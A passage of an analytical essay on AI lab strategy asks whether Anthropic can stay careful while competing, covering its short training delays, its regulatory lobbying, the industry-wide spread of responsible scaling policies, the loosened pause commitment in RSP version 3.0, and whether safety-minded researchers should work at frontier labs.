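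Anthropic's other experiment could do more. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,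 is scathing about the offer, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The delay is some evidence that competition doesn't force every leading lab to always go as fast as it can, but outsiders can't easily confirm that it was a real slowdown. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would expose such a trick.

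A six-week delay is too short to show whether rivals would slow down. A competitor that expects Anthropic back in January is under almost as much pressure as before. Labs also keep their training schedules private, so outsiders wouldn't notice if one responded by putting off a run for a few weeks. Karnofsky's prediction was about Anthropic leaving the race, which hasn't happened. A longer delay would be a better test, especially if evaluators inside several labs could see whether rivals changed their plans. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to.

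## Can a lab stay careful while it competes, and does its care spread?

Even a small speed-up does some harm, so a careful lab has to do enough good to make up for it. It won't if competition gradually makes it careless. Karnofsky raised this worry himself in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, writing that until AI threatens everyone, a lab can always argue that it must move fast today to be relevant later. The lab can still make this argument after it has raised money and trained a model, because it soon needs more money and a bigger model to keep its place.

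The LessWrong commenter who blamed Anthropic for earlier product releases thought the same pressure would turn a careful lab against any rule that substantially slowed progress, though not against regulation in general. A lab that says too loudly that everyone should slow down will find it hard to attract the investors and talented staff it needs. Karnofsky replied in 2023 that this was far from obvious, since a rule that affects every company needn't hurt any one of them, and big companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed everyone down. The commenter reasonably answered that no rule affects everyone equally, because smaller companies can use the time to catch up.

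### Anthropic's record on regulation

In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It was slower to back New York's similar RAISE Act. Co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic welcomed the law that December, after the governor signed it.

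This fits Karnofsky's reply, but it is an easy test. Anthropic was already publishing a framework of this kind, and when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it said the policy had been meant to encourage such transparency rules (Anthropic 2026).

A draft federal bill is a harder test. Anthropic had been circulating it confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026, five weeks after Amodei called for limits on the pace of AI. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called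 the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Anthropic may have judged that Congress would pass nothing stronger. Karnofsky mostly declined to discuss the company's lobbying with 80,000 Hours in 2025, but he defended its decision not to call for an AI licensing regime. He thought calling for one would have damaged Anthropic's credibility without producing the regime. He may well be right about licensing, but a lab can defend almost any weak proposal this way, just as it can always find a reason to move fast. GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund argue that if Anthropic thinks only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should be pushing harder for it.

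Anthropic has supported transparency rules, which the commenter's argument allowed for. But apart from Amodei's proposals in September, there is little sign that it has supported a rule that would slow it down substantially.

### How a careful lab might help, and who pays

By 2025 Karnofsky had sorted the benefits of a careful lab into three kinds. The one that excited him most was making safety measures easy to adopt. A lab can take an idea that might reduce risk, find out what goes wrong when a real company tries it, and fix the problems until competitors could use it with little burden. His example was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic uses them mainly against chemical and biological weapons.

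He also hoped for a race to the top in recruiting. If talented people prefer a responsible company, its rivals have to become more responsible to compete for them, and may invent safety measures of their own. A lab with popular, powerful models can also tell the world how people use them and how the models misbehave in tests, which helps even if no other company copies anything the lab does.

Wiblin asked how a company could bear the safety tax for all this and still have some of the best models. Karnofsky said he had once thought Anthropic might have to either drop out of the race or act just like everyone else. He answered that many of its best people work there precisely because they want to bear the tax. Their talent gives the company an advantage over its rivals, which it can use to do more safety work, and that attracts more such people. A lab can also keep the tax low by doing the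 expensive research once, at the start. He compared this to solar power, which needed a lot of subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

The recruiting advantage and the race to the top are in some tension. If rivals become equally responsible, the careful lab loses part of the advantage that offset the burden of being careful. That would still be a good outcome, since its rivals would by then carry a similar burden. It would be worse if rivals stayed careless and outspent it. Wiblin suggested that Anthropic might end up putting nearly all its resources into keeping up, and Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". He didn't know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier company in a few years. In late 2026 it still is, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of its effort goes into safety.

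### What other companies copied

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on the same idea. Anthropic says some companies now use filters against biological weapons much like its own.

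Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the testing group METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the idea with help from Karnofsky and Christiano and was already discussing it with several organisations. Some of these frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later. But a working example matters to politicians, because it is much easier to require something that companies already do. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policymakers he has dealt with care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without holding the industry back.

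The frameworks spread further than the safeguards did. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, cites "somewhat limited substantive uptake at other companies" as one reason precise commitments never became law. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. And a framework alone guarantees very little. Musk's xAI had one in July 2025, when an update led its Grok model to call itself Hitler.

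Karnofsky used to expect a race to the top in which companies competed over the wording of their policies. He now expects a few companies with committed staff to do good things in practice, and the others to feel pressure to match whatever outsiders can see. His new account is more believable, but that pressure favours measures that are visible and cheap. The most widely copied technique on his list is training models with human feedback, which also makes them more useful to customers, so companies had good reason to adopt it whether or not they cared about safety.

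Wiblin pressed Karnofsky on whether partial success is worth much, since the most reckless lab might determine the outcome. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police follow rules that criminals ignore, yet most countries have fairly good rule of law. He expects a similar result with AI if the leading companies take moderate precautions and their AIs help contain the rest. He conceded that there is a problem if the reckless companies are not behind. Biological weapons may also be an exception, because attack could be much easier than defence. The careful lab's good practices therefore matter most if the other leading companies adopt them, but leading companies also have the most to lose by slowing down to do so.

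### What the RSP promised

The RSP is the main test of whether a lab can stay careful while it competes. The 2023 version consisted of if-then rules. If a model could do something dangerous enough, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

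Many people took this as a firm promise. *RSPs are pauses done right* describes a hopeful scenario in which labs commit to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets. When a critic complained that Anthropic's conditions for pausing were unclear, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that they were "very clear". Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out.

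However, the original proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), included an exception. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it suggested letting a developer continue in some scenarios if it believed the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* likewise argues that a large risk calls for regulation.

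Anthropic's versions of the clause grew steadily wider:

| Version of the RSP | If the safeguards are not ready | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2 | Anthropic pauses | A rival passes, or is about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | Anthropic may continue, but has to explain its reasoning in a published report | None needed, because there is no promise to pause |

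Version 3.0 keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards, called ASL-3. Stronger ones, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it, but it now starts from a lower standard and will go higher if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. In return, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. If a competitor has more effective safeguards at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them.

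### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky started pushing for the new version in February 2025. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for RSPs. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to give regulators something to build on, and to produce more agreement about the risks.

He thinks the old policy did the first of these well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's models became harder to misuse for weapons because the policy got many busy teams to work on the problem together. The next level required much more. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The policy also gave the people assessing the models an incentive to find that a model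 hadn't crossed a threshold, because the company would have to stop if it had. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that finding, although he doesn't think Anthropic has made unreasonable calls so far.

His other reason is the "grey zone", in which a lab can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. METR assumed in its escape clause that a developer could one day announce that its models were dangerous and be believed. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

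This is a good argument against relying on a single moment of alarm, and against Anthropic's leaked bill, at least as The Next Web describes it. If a company with full access to its own model can't show in nine months that the model is dangerous, a government will rarely be able to show a court that catastrophe is imminent. The RSP's recommendations for the industry avoid this problem by having the developer make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic was therefore asking Congress for less than it says the industry needs.

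### Yielding to the race, or dropping an empty promise?

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic admitted in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promise. But he thinks people had relied on that promise, and he expects other labs to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that Anthropic has broken it. He also thinks the change goes well beyond the old escape clause. Version 2 let Anthropic relax its safeguards when a rival was already creating the danger, so that its own contribution would be small, whereas Anthropic can now cross a threshold first. He promised to admit in public that he was wrong if the company ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week training delay in November probably doesn't qualify.

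Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They think Anthropic's alternatives were to keep the promise and fall behind, or to keep it and later use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer that it dropped the promise and explained why. They still worry that other companies will loosen their policies without publishing more, and that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework", since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

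Anthropic made the change partly under pressure from competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the promise was probably worth little as a promise to pause. Even Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it.

The policy may have been more useful as a threat. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that soon after Anthropic adopted it, the company's security team said it couldn't comply without more people, and got them. He expects public embarrassment and annoyed bosses to motivate people well enough in future, though he accepts that this is an open question.

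The change also makes it harder to answer the worry that a lab can always find a reason to move fast. In the old RSP, Anthropic at least tried to specify when it would have to stop. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead with a model that it considers high-risk if it explains why, so it can still argue for moving fast after the danger has arrived. Karnofsky says he personally would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve politically.

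### Should worried people work there?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined anyway because he thought he could do good in that job. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued against working at such companies in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026).

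Carlsmith was deciding about one job, while Bengio was addressing everyone in that position. One person's departure changes little about a company's speed or reputation. If most safety-minded staff left, the careful lab would suffer most, because it depends on them for the talent advantage that offsets its safety tax. A lab that employs few such people would be little affected. This is the best reason to doubt Bengio's advice, provided that the careful lab really is using its advantage to offset that tax.

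Karnofsky's rule of thumb is that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should go to the most responsible company they can find, and the others to less responsible ones. If most of them went to the worst companies, labs would no longer gain recruits by being careful. But he also observes that when safety staff leave a company, it tends to replace them with people from capabilities work. This supports Bengio's side, because leaving would then reduce safety research by less than it seems to, and would take some people off the work of making AI more powerful.

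Karnofsky says he would never tell a recruit to join Anthropic because of its RSP. He would instead go through about 20 things the company has done and compare them with its competitors' behaviour. This is a sensible way to choose between labs, but the most responsible lab may still be taking risks that nobody should take. Since the RSP no longer specifies when Anthropic must stop, employees have to judge for themselves when to leave, and many of them own shares that give them a reason to stay.
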